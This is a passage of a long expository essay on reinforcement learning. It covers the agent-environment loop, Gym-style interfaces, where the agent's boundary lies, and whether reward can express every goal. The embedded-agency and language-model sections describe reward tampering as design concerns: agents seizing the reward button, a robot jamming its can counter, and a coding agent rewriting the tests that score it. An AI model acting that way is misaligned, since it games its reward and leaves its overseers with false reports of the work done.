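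Csaba Szepesvári's short *Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) divides its material into algorithms that predict values under a given policy and algorithms that look for a better policy. It also opens with a loop, but the two boxes are a controller and a system. The engineers' vocabulary was therefore still usable twelve years after the footnote, and the loop does not depend on the word "agent".

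Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (first released in 2024 and since revised) groups methods by whether they learn values, policies or models, and has a chapter on language models. Murphy gives the agent an internal state, which it updates after each observation and uses to choose its next action. Memory is therefore part of the agent, whereas Sutton and Barto have the environment prepare the state. This small change to the diagram makes it easier for students to ask what an agent remembers and how.

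All these authors teach much the same mathematics, and a student could learn it from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis without ever thinking of RL as the study of agents. That description seems right because of the problem that Sutton and Barto pose before they introduce the mathematics.

### Reset and step

Software made the loop harder to avoid than any textbook could. In 2009 Brian Tanner and Adam White published RL-Glue, a protocol that let an agent and an environment run as separate programs, even in different programming languages, and exchange messages. The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues described in 2013, turned dozens of Atari games into environments of the same form. The agent receives the screen image, chooses a joystick action, and gets the change in score as its reward. DeepMind then combined Q-learning with a neural network and in 2015 reported results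 on 49 of these games, using the same design for all of them.

OpenAI's Gym, from 2016, reduced the exchange to two calls. One, `reset`, starts an episode and returns the first observation. The other, `step`, takes an action and returns what follows. In the current version, Gymnasium, which the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains, the whole loop looks roughly like this:

```
observation, info = env.reset()
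finished = False
while not finished:
    action = choose(observation)
    observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    finished = terminated or truncated
```

A researcher can try the same learner on a hundred tasks by changing the environment's name, or compare ten learners on one task by changing the implementation of `choose`. Before such tools existed, Barto and colleagues had to build their own version of the pole-balancing task to compare their system with BOXES, and small differences between two people's simulations could spoil a comparison.

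Gym's developers deliberately standardised the environment and left the agent to the user, so that people could write agents in whatever style they liked. That was sensible for a software library, but it is also a clear instance of the habit Abel and colleagues criticise, of modelling environments and neglecting agents. The word `choose` covers everything the agent remembers, computes and learns, and Gym has no common format for describing any of it. The loop itself did not force Gym's choice, since RL-Glue did have an interface for agents. But that interface specified only when to call the agent, not how the agent worked.

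Gymnasium reports separately whether an episode really ended (`terminated`) or was interrupted, for example by a time limit (`truncated`). Earlier versions of Gym had a single signal, `done`, for both. This detail of the interface can change what an agent learns. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that a pole stays up, γ is 0.99, and a time limit stops each episode after 500 steps. If the pole would stay up forever, the discounted return from any step is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A learner that treats the time limit as a fall assigns the last step a value of only 1, because it counts no reward after that step. The correct value is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

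The interface hides other assumptions. The environment doesn't change until the agent calls `step`, so there is no penalty for slow computation, whereas a real pole keeps falling while its controller calculates. Russell and Subramanian's slow program, which misses every other letter, would miss none here because the next letter wouldn't arrive until the program had acted. Calling `reset` instantly returns a simulated robot with a dead battery to the start, but in a real office somebody has to fetch it.

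Researchers can also change the learner's problem without changing the loop, by altering what passes between the game and the learner. DeepMind's researchers decided how much of the past their program needed, and gave it the last four screen images together because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. They also cut every positive reward to 1, which made learning more stable across games with very different scores. In *Ms. Pac-Man* a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost 200, but the learner received a reward of 1 for either. Both decisions were reasonable, but neither is visible in the calls to `step`.

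Developers kept the loop when they began to train language models as agents. OpenEnv, a library that Meta and Hugging Face introduced in October 2025, uses the familiar `reset` and `step` methods. In a programming task, `reset` might load a project with a bug, each action might be a command for the computer to run, and the observation would be the output. The reward might be 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise.

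The designer of such an environment has to decide what counts as a step. A model writes a 500-token answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the answer can be treated as 500 actions or as one. If each token is a step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward at the end is discounted to less than 1% of its value at the first token, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007. If the whole answer is one step, the reward counts in full. Setting γ to 1 removes this difference, but with 500 steps the learner still has to work out which tokens contributed to the reward.

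It is also unclear where the agent ends and the environment begins. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect opened a public collection of environments, each of which packages the tasks and the scoring rule with the code that manages the model's tools and the text it receives. Many people would call that code part of the agent.

Some definitions of the field now include the environment. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, RL in artificial intelligence means a class of learning environments and the algorithms that agents can use to solve them. In cognitive science, it usually means the way animals, including people, learn to make choices that bring rewards and avoid punishments. Psychologists therefore use the term to talk about agents, while AI researchers may use it to talk mainly about tasks.

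### The Turing Award

Barto and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which shows how far the field had risen. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell, Simon and Feigenbaum had won it decades earlier for work in the kind of AI that had left trial-and-error learning at the margins. ACM honoured Barto and Sutton for both the conceptual and the algorithmic foundations of RL, and so for how they framed the problem as well as for their methods.

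The winners described their achievement in more than one way. Barto told Communications of the ACM that, from a mathematical perspective, he could see much of the field as a collection of engineering tools. Sutton agreed that one could view RL as a set of tools rather than a model of the mind, and noted that developers use those tools in large language models. But he did not want people to reduce the subject to rewards, penalties and trial and error. In his view, it also includes agents that learn a model of their world and reason with it.

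## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Sutton and Barto's textbook treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. The boundary therefore marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. A Rubik's Cube is part of the environment even for a person who knows exactly how it works, and that person may still fail to solve it.

Under this rule, most of a robot is part of the environment. This includes the can robot's motors, gripper and camera, since a motor can stall and a lens can get dirty whatever the agent decides. A person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs are also part of the environment. So is the calculation of the reward, even when it happens in the same body or computer as the agent, because the reward defines the task. If the agent could set its own reward, it could give itself any number it liked without doing the task.

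Other textbooks place the boundary between agent and environment further out. Russell and Norvig's agents have their own sensors and effectors. *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a chapter of another AI textbook, describes agents as acting through a body. Its examples of agents include a worm, a lamp and a corporation.

Taken literally, Sutton and Barto's rule about control leaves very little inside the agent. A Q-learning agent can choose any action, but it cannot choose its step size, and the learning rule determines its value estimates. Sutton and Barto obviously don't mean to put the learning rule in the environment. They also write that in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards determines the boundary. This gives a better definition, in which the agent is whatever turns states and rewards into actions. The rule about control then becomes advice to choose actions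 that the agent can really set.

### Driving a car

One of their exercises asks where the line should go for somebody driving a car. They suggest four sets of actions, and each one makes a different thing the agent:

| Actions | The agent | The environment |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle twitches | Brain | Limbs, car and road |
| Pedals and steering wheel | Brain and limbs | Car and road |
| Turning forces at the tyres | Brain, limbs and car | Road |
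| Destinations | Whatever picks the destination | Driving skill, limbs, car and road |

If control has to be absolute, the muscles are the best of the four places to draw the boundary, because a foot can slip off a pedal and an engine can fail to turn the wheels. But muscles can cramp, so even that boundary is too far out. Applying the rule keeps moving the boundary inwards, without determining where it should stop.

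The purpose of the model helps decide where to draw the line between agent and environment. A driving agent that only picks destinations can learn that the station road is slow on Fridays, but it cannot learn to brake earlier. The line also determines what counts as a change in the environment. If the line is at the pedals, switching to a car with sharper brakes changes the environment, and the driver has to adapt to it. If the line is at the tyres, the same switch changes the agent and leaves the road as it was.

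Sutton and Barto ask whether there is a fundamental reason to draw the line between agent and environment in one place rather than another, and their examples suggest that the choice depends on the task. For a robot arm that should move quickly and smoothly, the actions are the voltages applied to the motors. For a vat of bacteria that produces a chemical, the actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, and lower-level controllers bring the vat to those targets. These controllers are part of the environment, even though cyberneticists took a regulator with a set point as their model of a purposeful machine.

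The boundary can also move. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains more control. For example, someone learning to drive watches what the clutch does, while an experienced driver just changes gear.

### A battery monitor inside a robot

Sutton and Barto also allow one machine to contain several agents. In their example, one agent monitors the robot's battery, and its environment is the rest of the robot plus the office. If a second agent planned the robot's routes, each agent would be part of the other's environment, because neither could set the other's decisions at will.

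This is convenient until both of them learn. Searching on a low battery killed the can robot's battery 60% of the time. Suppose that figure came from a route planner that takes a long route two times in three and a short one otherwise. The battery dies on 85% of the long routes and 10% of the short ones. If the planner learns to take only the short route, the risk falls to 10%. Searching on a low battery is then worth about 15.38 to the battery monitor, compared with 15.25 for recharging, so the monitor's old policy is no longer the best, even though the battery, the office and the cans haven't changed.

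*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) analyses the case where an agent's environment contains other learners. If the others keep their policies fixed during an episode, averaging over their choices gives an ordinary MDP that exactly matches what the remaining agent experiences. When they update between episodes, that agent faces a series of different MDPs, and a pattern that most of its successes share, such as finding the key before going to the door, may stop being useful. Malenfant proves that the time such a pattern is guaranteed to last scales inversely with the others' learning rate, so halving that rate roughly doubles the guaranteed time.

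Malenfant describes this as the boundary moving. It seems more accurate to say that the environment changes while the boundary stays where it was, since the monitor's inputs and commands are the same. The loop still describes the monitor correctly, but theorems that assume a fixed MDP no longer apply.

### Values depend on the line

Programs that play Atari games usually shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. Counting this step as part of the agent or as part of the environment does not change how the program behaves. But Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the optimal value function differs between the two cases, so it is unclear which function the program is supposed to learn.

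His smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner's input doesn't distinguish A from B, so it can only estimate a reward of 0.5 for both.

| | Blur belongs to the agent | Blur belongs to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| States | A and B | One |
| True value | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Learner's estimate | 0.5 in both | 0.5 |
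| Average squared error | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed reward | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row comes from a standard kind of theorem, which guarantees that

reward ≥ best possible reward − 2√(C × (ε + approximation error))

Here C measures how well the data cover the available actions, and ε is the error from limited data. In the example C is 1 and ε is 0, and the approximation error is the average squared error in the table. With the blur inside the agent, the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is worthless because no reward is below 0. Yet the learner has the same data, makes the same estimate and earns the same reward in both columns.

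Jiang's remedy is to require estimates to be correct only on average, over data that the learner could collect by acting, rather than in every state. An estimate of 0.5 meets that requirement wherever the line is, and the guarantee is 0.5 in both columns. He extends the method to fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly fits a value function to recorded experience and is the prototype of DeepMind's Atari program.

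The new guarantee compares the learner only with the best policy that its own set of functions can express. It doesn't use the best policy overall, because that also depends on where the line is drawn. Suppose we add a second action to the example that gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. The best policy then gets an average reward of 1 if A and B are separate states, but 0.5 if they are one state. The average reward of a given policy doesn't depend on the line, since anyone can run the policy and measure it.

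The boundary between agent and environment matters in practice when a learner imitates an expert. A computer game's "random" events come from a generator in its memory, so a planning program that copies the whole memory can foresee them all. In a hypothetical game, guessing a coin toss correctly scores 1, guessing wrongly scores 0 and passing scores 0.9. An expert that can read the generator always guesses, and is always right. A learner that imitates it without seeing the generator guesses at random and scores 0.5 on average, although it could score 0.9 by passing. Jiang proves that demonstrations of optimal play can be completely useless to a learner that sees less than the expert.

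The agent-environment loop can still serve as a description. Many algorithms behave the same way wherever one draws the boundary between agent and environment, and Jiang doesn't want to abandon ordinary analyses, which are easier to work with. But the result limits what a theorem about "the" optimal value function can mean when the learner sees less than the full state.

### Notebooks and breadcrumbs

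In her 2020 essay *What Is an Agent?*, Anna Harutyunyan asked what belongs inside the agent. One of her examples is the physicist Niels Bohr's case of a person with a stick, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick can be an object in the world or part of how they act and observe.

Memory is a harder case than sticks. In an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. Critics replied that constantly using an object doesn't make it part of one's mind.

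Under Sutton and Barto's rule of arbitrary control, the case for counting Otto's notebook as part of the agent is, oddly, stronger than the case for counting Inga's memory. Otto can write anything he likes in the notebook or tear out a page, but Inga cannot forget the address at will.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, trace the sharp boundary between agent and environment to the Markov assumption. If the state already contains everything relevant, an agent never needs to take notes or organize its workspace. If it doesn't, the agent's actions help build the state it will later rely on, and they think the agent and its surroundings are then better understood together. This view may explain more, but the agent-environment loop can represent Otto's notebook either as his memory or as part of an environment he acts on by reading and writing, and he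 reaches the museum under both descriptions.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince et al., 2026) measures how much memory an environment can supply. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier. For example, a folded page corner shows that the reader has opened the book to that page before. The paper proves that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without making the next observation harder to predict.

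Martin and colleagues simulated agents that looked for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid and could see only the cells around them. When the shortest path was visible, a simple learner with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 weights did without the visible path. But the experimenters had drawn this path, so it was closer to a signpost than to a memory. In the more convincing test, a path formed as the agent moved around, and they found evidence of the effect there too. The agents had no instruction to use the path as a memory. Counting only the weights inside an agent may therefore understate the resources available to it.

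### Agents inside their environment

The accounts so far assume a boundary between agent and environment, even if they disagree about where it lies. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Their character Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed channels for input and output, and she is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, and she can think about and alter herself.

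Emmy's size is mainly a problem for theories of perfect rationality. Demski and Garrabrant's contrasting example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself. Q-learning needs no model of the world, so it can run on a machine much smaller than its environment. But it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy unless it can keep a separate estimate for every pair of state and action, or something close to that.

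Self-knowledge causes a stranger problem. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To ask what would happen if it took the $5, it might use the usual formula for a conditional probability:

P(outcome | takes $5) = P(outcome and takes $5) / P(takes $5)

The numerator and denominator are both zero, so the formula gives no answer. An ordinary RL agent avoids this by exploring. If it picks at random one time in ten, it sometimes takes the $5 and sees what happens. Exploring only helps where trying the wrong action does no serious harm.

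The most practical worry is about reward. If people reward an agent by pressing a button, a capable enough agent will do better by seizing the button than by working out what they want. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that some kinds of advanced agent would take control of their own inputs, according to MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Demski and Garrabrant argue that moving the button inside the agent doesn't help, because the agent still has a motive to tamper with it.

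They prefer an idea of Daniel Dewey's, in which the agent scores each plan by the standard it has now. Suppose the can robot could either collect ten cans or jam its counter so that it reads 1,000. An ordinary RL agent predicts the counter's reading under each plan, so it jams the counter. Dewey's agent predicts the number of cans collected, which is ten under the first plan and none under the second, so it collects the cans. Somebody still has to specify the standard, though. If it is human satisfaction, a plan to give people a drug that makes them easy to satisfy would score well.

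The loop can describe the robot that jams its counter. If its table includes a row for "jam the counter" with a reward of 1,000, solving the Bellman equation selects that action. Sutton and Barto require only that the agent cannot set the reward at will, and this robot meets that requirement because it has to do work to jam the counter. The loop correctly predicts the robot's behavior, so the mistake lies in the designer's assumption that the counter's reading stood for cans.

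Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and let the environment rewrite the agent. In one version, the agent proposes its own next program at each step, and the environment returns the program it will actually have. In the full version, the environment also does the agent's computing. The value of the history so far is then

Σ over possible next contents of the agent's region: probability × (discounted utility + value of the longer history)

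The formula now contains only a region of the world, the probabilities of what that region will contain next, and a score, with no terms for actions or observations. As an illustration, Orseau and Ring imagine a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and the score is 1 as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside may destroy it. The agent may also drift away from its original cells, and Orseau and Ring write that the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear".

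They also show that no RL agent can do as well as every other agent in all such worlds. For any agent, there is a world that reads its program, gives it a reward of 0 forever and gives every other agent a reward of 1. This limits what theorems can prove, but it isn't very troubling, since no design could protect an agent against a world that singles it out. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the framework elegant but faults it for not specifying how to compute its numerical values.

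Rewriting the agent's program is the one difficulty in this area that threatens the loop as a description. If somebody updates the can robot's software overnight, we can say that one agent stopped and another started, or treat the software version as part of the state. Either approach works while updates are rare and arrive by one route. But if any event in the office could alter any part of the program, there is no longer a stable policy to evaluate, and "the agent" is only a name for the part of the world that somebody has chosen to watch. How much this matters depends on how often the world changes the agent other than through its inputs.

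### Is a thermostat an agent?

Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even the question of whether something is an agent has no answer until one has made some choices. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. (They take these conditions largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues.)
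2. Judging whether a system meets each condition requires a commitment that the system itself does not settle.
3. A reference frame is a set of such commitments, so whether a system is an agent depends on the frame.

A thermostat's boundary, for example, could go around the casing or also include the furnace. By Sutton and Barto's rule, the sensor and switch would both belong to the environment, and the agent would be only the comparison between the temperature and the dial setting.

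Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which causes the model includes. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone reversed its wires, but Ashby's homeostat does. If the model also includes the electrician who installed the thermostat, the two together meet the definition, because the electrician would have wired the thermostat differently if its actions had different effects.

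Goals are even easier to find. A broken thermostat that is stuck on 20 °C perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 °C". In RL terms, any behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero, because every policy then earns the same. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as preferring simple explanations. Adaptation is ambiguous in the same way, since a working thermostat's output changes with the temperature but the rule that produces the output never changes.

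The argument is strongest on goals, and I think it proves less than its conclusion claims.

The premises are only that the commitments make a difference in many cases, so a bird may still be an agent, and a brick not, under every sensible frame. The choices are also less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues suggest. Describing a working thermostat as keeping the room at 20 °C lets us predict what it will do when someone opens a window or the sun comes out. For the broken thermostat, the goal adds nothing to "it is stuck". The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed this kind of usefulness as the test for treating something as an agent, and Abel and colleagues mention it as one possible way to choose a frame. They leave open how to choose, and they don't define a frame mathematically.

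Philosophers of action often require more of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception in which agency involves intentional action caused by mental states and events. A thermostat doesn't qualify unless we credit it with something like beliefs. Frame-dependence doesn't undermine the agent-environment loop, because anyone who uses the loop has already chosen a boundary and a reward. It is more of a problem for a science of agents, whose practitioners have to explain which choices they make and why.

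### Language models with memory and tools

Recent surveys of language-model agents draw the line between agent and environment in different places, mostly because they classify memory differently. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a version of Sutton and Barto's rule, in which the environment is whatever the agent cannot modify. Wikipedia, a compiler and a second model that judges the answers are outside the agent, while working memory and any prompts the agent can edit are inside. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) likewise gives the agent its own explicit memory and an interface to external tools. But *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) counts changing a shared memory buffer as an action on the external environment, in the same category as editing a software repository.

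The two verdicts on memory are compatible if they depend on whether other agents can also write to it. Private notes resemble Otto's notebook, while other agents can overwrite a shared buffer. The repository is a bigger problem for the 2025 survey's rule. A coding agent can modify every file in the repository, so the rule would make the repository part of the agent, which few people would accept.

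*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) treats the model's weights as the agent's store of knowledge, and the recent conversation and tool records as its short-term memory. By a strict test of control, both would belong to the environment, because a model usually cannot change its weights while it works and cannot change what a user has typed. It is simpler to define the agent by its interface, as with the Q-learning agent. The agent is then whatever takes in text and produces text and tool calls. Someone who wants to train the model alone can draw the boundary around it and treat its notes as part of the environment, while a comparison of two finished products would count the notes and the code that manages them as part of each agent.

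Designers have less freedom in where they place the reward. Suppose a coding agent receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass, and the tests are in the repository it is editing. It can then get the same reward by fixing the bug or by rewriting the tests. Sutton and Barto require that the agent be unable to change the reward arbitrarily, which here means keeping the tests that determine the reward where the agent cannot edit them.

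## Whether reward can express every goal

Keeping the tests where a coding agent cannot edit them protects the reward, but it doesn't ensure that the reward describes what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto assume in their textbook that some reward can always describe it. This assumption, called the reward hypothesis, is that every goal or purpose can be adequately described as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the signal being the reward. A scalar is a single number, and the expected value is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

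The textbook's historical notes credit Michael Littman with suggesting the hypothesis, while most papers, like Murphy's overview, cite a web page that Sutton wrote in 2004. Both can be right, because Littman seems to have suggested the idea privately and Sutton published the wording. Littman also co-authored a paper that cites Sutton's page.

John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that if this definition is right, and every goal amounts to maximising reward, then anyone who solves the reinforcement learning problem has also built AI.

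Arguments about the hypothesis often confuse three questions: whether some reward can express a given goal, whether writing down a reward is a good way to specify that goal, and whether a system trained on a reward comes to pursue it. In chess, a reward of 1 for winning expresses the goal exactly, but it is hard to learn from because every move before the last earns nothing. A program that has learned to win may have only habits that produce good moves, without representing the reward internally.

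### A goal that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered a designer who can convey a task to a learner only through a reward. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that the learner might produce. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the latest state, action and next state.

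Their most instructive case has two states and two actions, and the action doesn't affect which state comes next. Suppose a robot cooks every Saturday and Sunday, and can make either fish or pasta. The state is the day. Its owner wants variety, so fish on Saturdays and pasta on Sundays is fine, and so is the reverse, but the same dish on both days isn't.

With γ at 0.9 and a start on a Saturday, all the Saturdays together have a weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26 in the return, and the Sundays have 0.9 + 0.9³ + … = 4.74. The value of a policy is therefore

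value = 5.26 × reward for Saturday's dish + 4.74 × reward for Sunday's dish

Write F₁ and P₁ for the Saturday term when the dish is fish or pasta, and F₂ and P₂ for the Sunday term.

| Saturday | Sunday | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Pasta | Yes | F₁ + P₂ |
| Pasta | Fish | Yes | P₁ + F₂ |
| Fish | Fish | No | F₁ + F₂ |
| Pasta | Pasta | No | P₁ + P₂ |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to F₁ + P₁ + F₂ + P₂, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, with value V, then the unacceptable values also add up to 2V. Neither can exceed the optimal value V, so both must equal V. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. Changing the discount rate doesn't help, because it changes only the weights.

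The owner can still get varied dinners by rewarding fish on Saturdays and pasta on Sundays, but that reward expresses a narrower goal. If the shop runs out of fish one Saturday, the robot makes pasta on both days, because pasta still earns the reward on Sunday.

Adding the last dish to the state removes the problem. The owner gives no reward for the first dinner, then gives a reward of 1 whenever the dish differs from the last one. Both acceptable policies have a return of 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9, while making the same dish every time has a return of 0. If the shop has no fish on Saturday, the robot makes pasta and then switches to fish on Sunday.

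So the proof shows only that a goal can be inexpressible relative to a particular state. Abel and colleagues acknowledged that rewards could depend on history, but kept to Markov rewards because they are standard in RL and histories quickly become unmanageable. If the owner's rule concerned the last ten dinners, each day would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions.

They also checked whether such goals turn up outside specially built examples. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time and tested whether a reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share without one rose as the policies in a set differed more from each other. The problem is therefore common among random sets of policies, but people don't choose goals at random, so the result is weak evidence of how often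 a real designer would run into it.

A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, as in the dinner example, so finding a suitable reward means solving a set of linear inequalities. An algorithm by Abel and colleagues does this efficiently, and either returns a reward or reports that none exists. It requires a description of the environment. The researchers also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them.

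Another of their counterexamples concerns states the agent never reaches. Suppose Alice wants a guard who would refuse a bribe, in a building where nobody ever offers one. An honest guard and a corrupt one do the same things there, so every reward function gives them the same return. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that goals concern only what happens. This assumption is sensible for a task, but scientists who study agents would presumably want to distinguish the two guards.

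### Five conditions

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals a reward can express. They define a history as a finite sequence of observations and actions, and treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between gambles over them. One policy is better than another if the histories it produces are preferable from some time onwards. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks policies in the same order. They let the discount vary from step to step, which covers both tasks that end and tasks that don't.

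Under this interpretation, a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged |
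| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same first step before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. They guarantee that every history can be given a number so that the better gamble always has the higher average. The reward for a step could then be the amount by which it raises that number. But this reward might depend on everything that had happened before, and the agent would then need a complete memory to work it out.

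The fifth axiom is new, and it lets the reward depend on the latest step alone. It gives

worth of a step followed by a future = reward for the step + discount × worth of the future

which has the same shape as the Bellman equation. Suppose one future is worth 10 and another is worth 4. If a first step has a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.9, putting it in front makes them worth 11 and 5.6. The gap shrinks from 6 to 5.4. A first step can shrink a gap like this, or close it, but it can never reverse it.

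The dinner goal breaks the fifth axiom because Saturday's dish can reverse the preference between Sunday's dishes. Pasta on Sunday is better than fish if Saturday's dinner was fish, but worse if it was pasta. Once the state includes the last dish, the conflict disappears because "pasta after fish" and "pasta after pasta" count as different steps.

A version of the theorem has been proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so the mathematics is not in dispute. It is still an open question whether everything people call a goal satisfies the axioms.

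### Incomparable goods and the Allais choices

In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues question completeness. They ask how anyone could measure walking on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length.

Someone with no preference between the walk and the breakfast may be indifferent, or may find them incomparable, which completeness rules out. A small improvement to one option can tell these apart. If the person is indifferent, adding a good cup of coffee to the breakfast should make them prefer it to the walk. If they still have no preference, the two options were not equally good. No reward can reproduce that pattern. If the walk and the breakfast both earn 5 and the coffee adds 0.1, the breakfast with coffee earns more than the walk.

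A designer can reply that a machine has to do something, so the designer may as well choose the numbers. I think that is fair when building an agent. It is less convincing when describing one, because a person can pick the walk without judging it to be at least as good as the breakfast.

Independence faces an older objection. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published choices of this kind:

| Option | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
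|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, because the million is certain. They also choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million, because the chances are almost equal and the prize is bigger. Let m be the reward for $1 million, f the reward for $5 million, and 0 the reward for nothing. If people choose the higher expected reward, the first choice means m > 0.10f + 0.89m, so 0.11m > 0.10f. The second choice means 0.10f > 0.11m. These inequalities contradict each other, so no rewards for the three outcomes can produce both choices.

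Abel and colleagues conclude that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals, which is too strong. If $1 million has a reward of 1 and $5 million has a reward of 1.05, then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.995, so a reward maximiser chooses A, the certain million. It also prefers C, worth 0.11, to D, worth 0.105. A reward can therefore express ordinary caution, but not caution that applies only when one of the options is certain.

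Bowling and colleagues answer evidence of this kind by separating goals from behaviour, since people may make choices that don't serve their goals. Another reply is that the table leaves out regret. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than winning nothing in a lottery one expected to lose. If a million is worth 1, five million is worth 1.2 and regret subtracts 2, then A is worth 1 and B 0.99, while C is worth 0.11 and D 0.12, so the usual choices of A and D are consistent.

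This is the same repair as adding the last dish to the state, except that the robot could observe what was added there. If theorists may add anything to the description of an outcome, no pattern of choices could count against the hypothesis, and we would learn nothing about goals from it.

### One number or several

Peter Vamplew and colleagues made the best-known case against a single reward in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), a reply to *Reward Is Enough*. They argued that intelligent behaviour involves several objectives at once, and that agents should receive a separate reward for each.

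Part of their case is mathematical. Take an autonomous taxi that should be both quick and safe:

| Driving style | Speed score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Slow | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |

The obvious way to combine speed and safety into a single reward is to add their scores, with weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety. Fast driving, which scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, then earns 10w. Slow driving has the reverse scores and earns 10(1 − w), so at least one of the two earns 5 or more. Moderate driving scores 4 on both and always earns 4. No choice of weights makes it the best option, although many passengers would prefer it.

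This example rules out weighted sums, but a defender of scalar reward can use a different formula. If the reward at the end of each trip is the lower of the two scores, moderate driving earns 4 and the other styles earn 0. This again requires memory, because the taxi has to keep running scores during the trip, but the reward is still a single number.

Vamplew and colleagues argue more convincingly that an agent can adapt faster to a change in its owner's priorities if it tracks each objective separately. Suppose the can robot's owner first says that rescues don't matter, so that never recharging is best, and later decides that each rescue should count as a loss of three cans. A robot that had kept separate records of cans and rescues could switch policies at once, while one that had learned only their combined value would have to learn again.

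Even with separate records, the robot needs a rule for trading cans against rescues. If that rule satisfies the five axioms, then by the theorem a reward can express it. An agent can also make separate predictions while pursuing a single reward. So this is a good argument for giving agents more information than one number, but it doesn't provide an example of a goal that one number cannot express.

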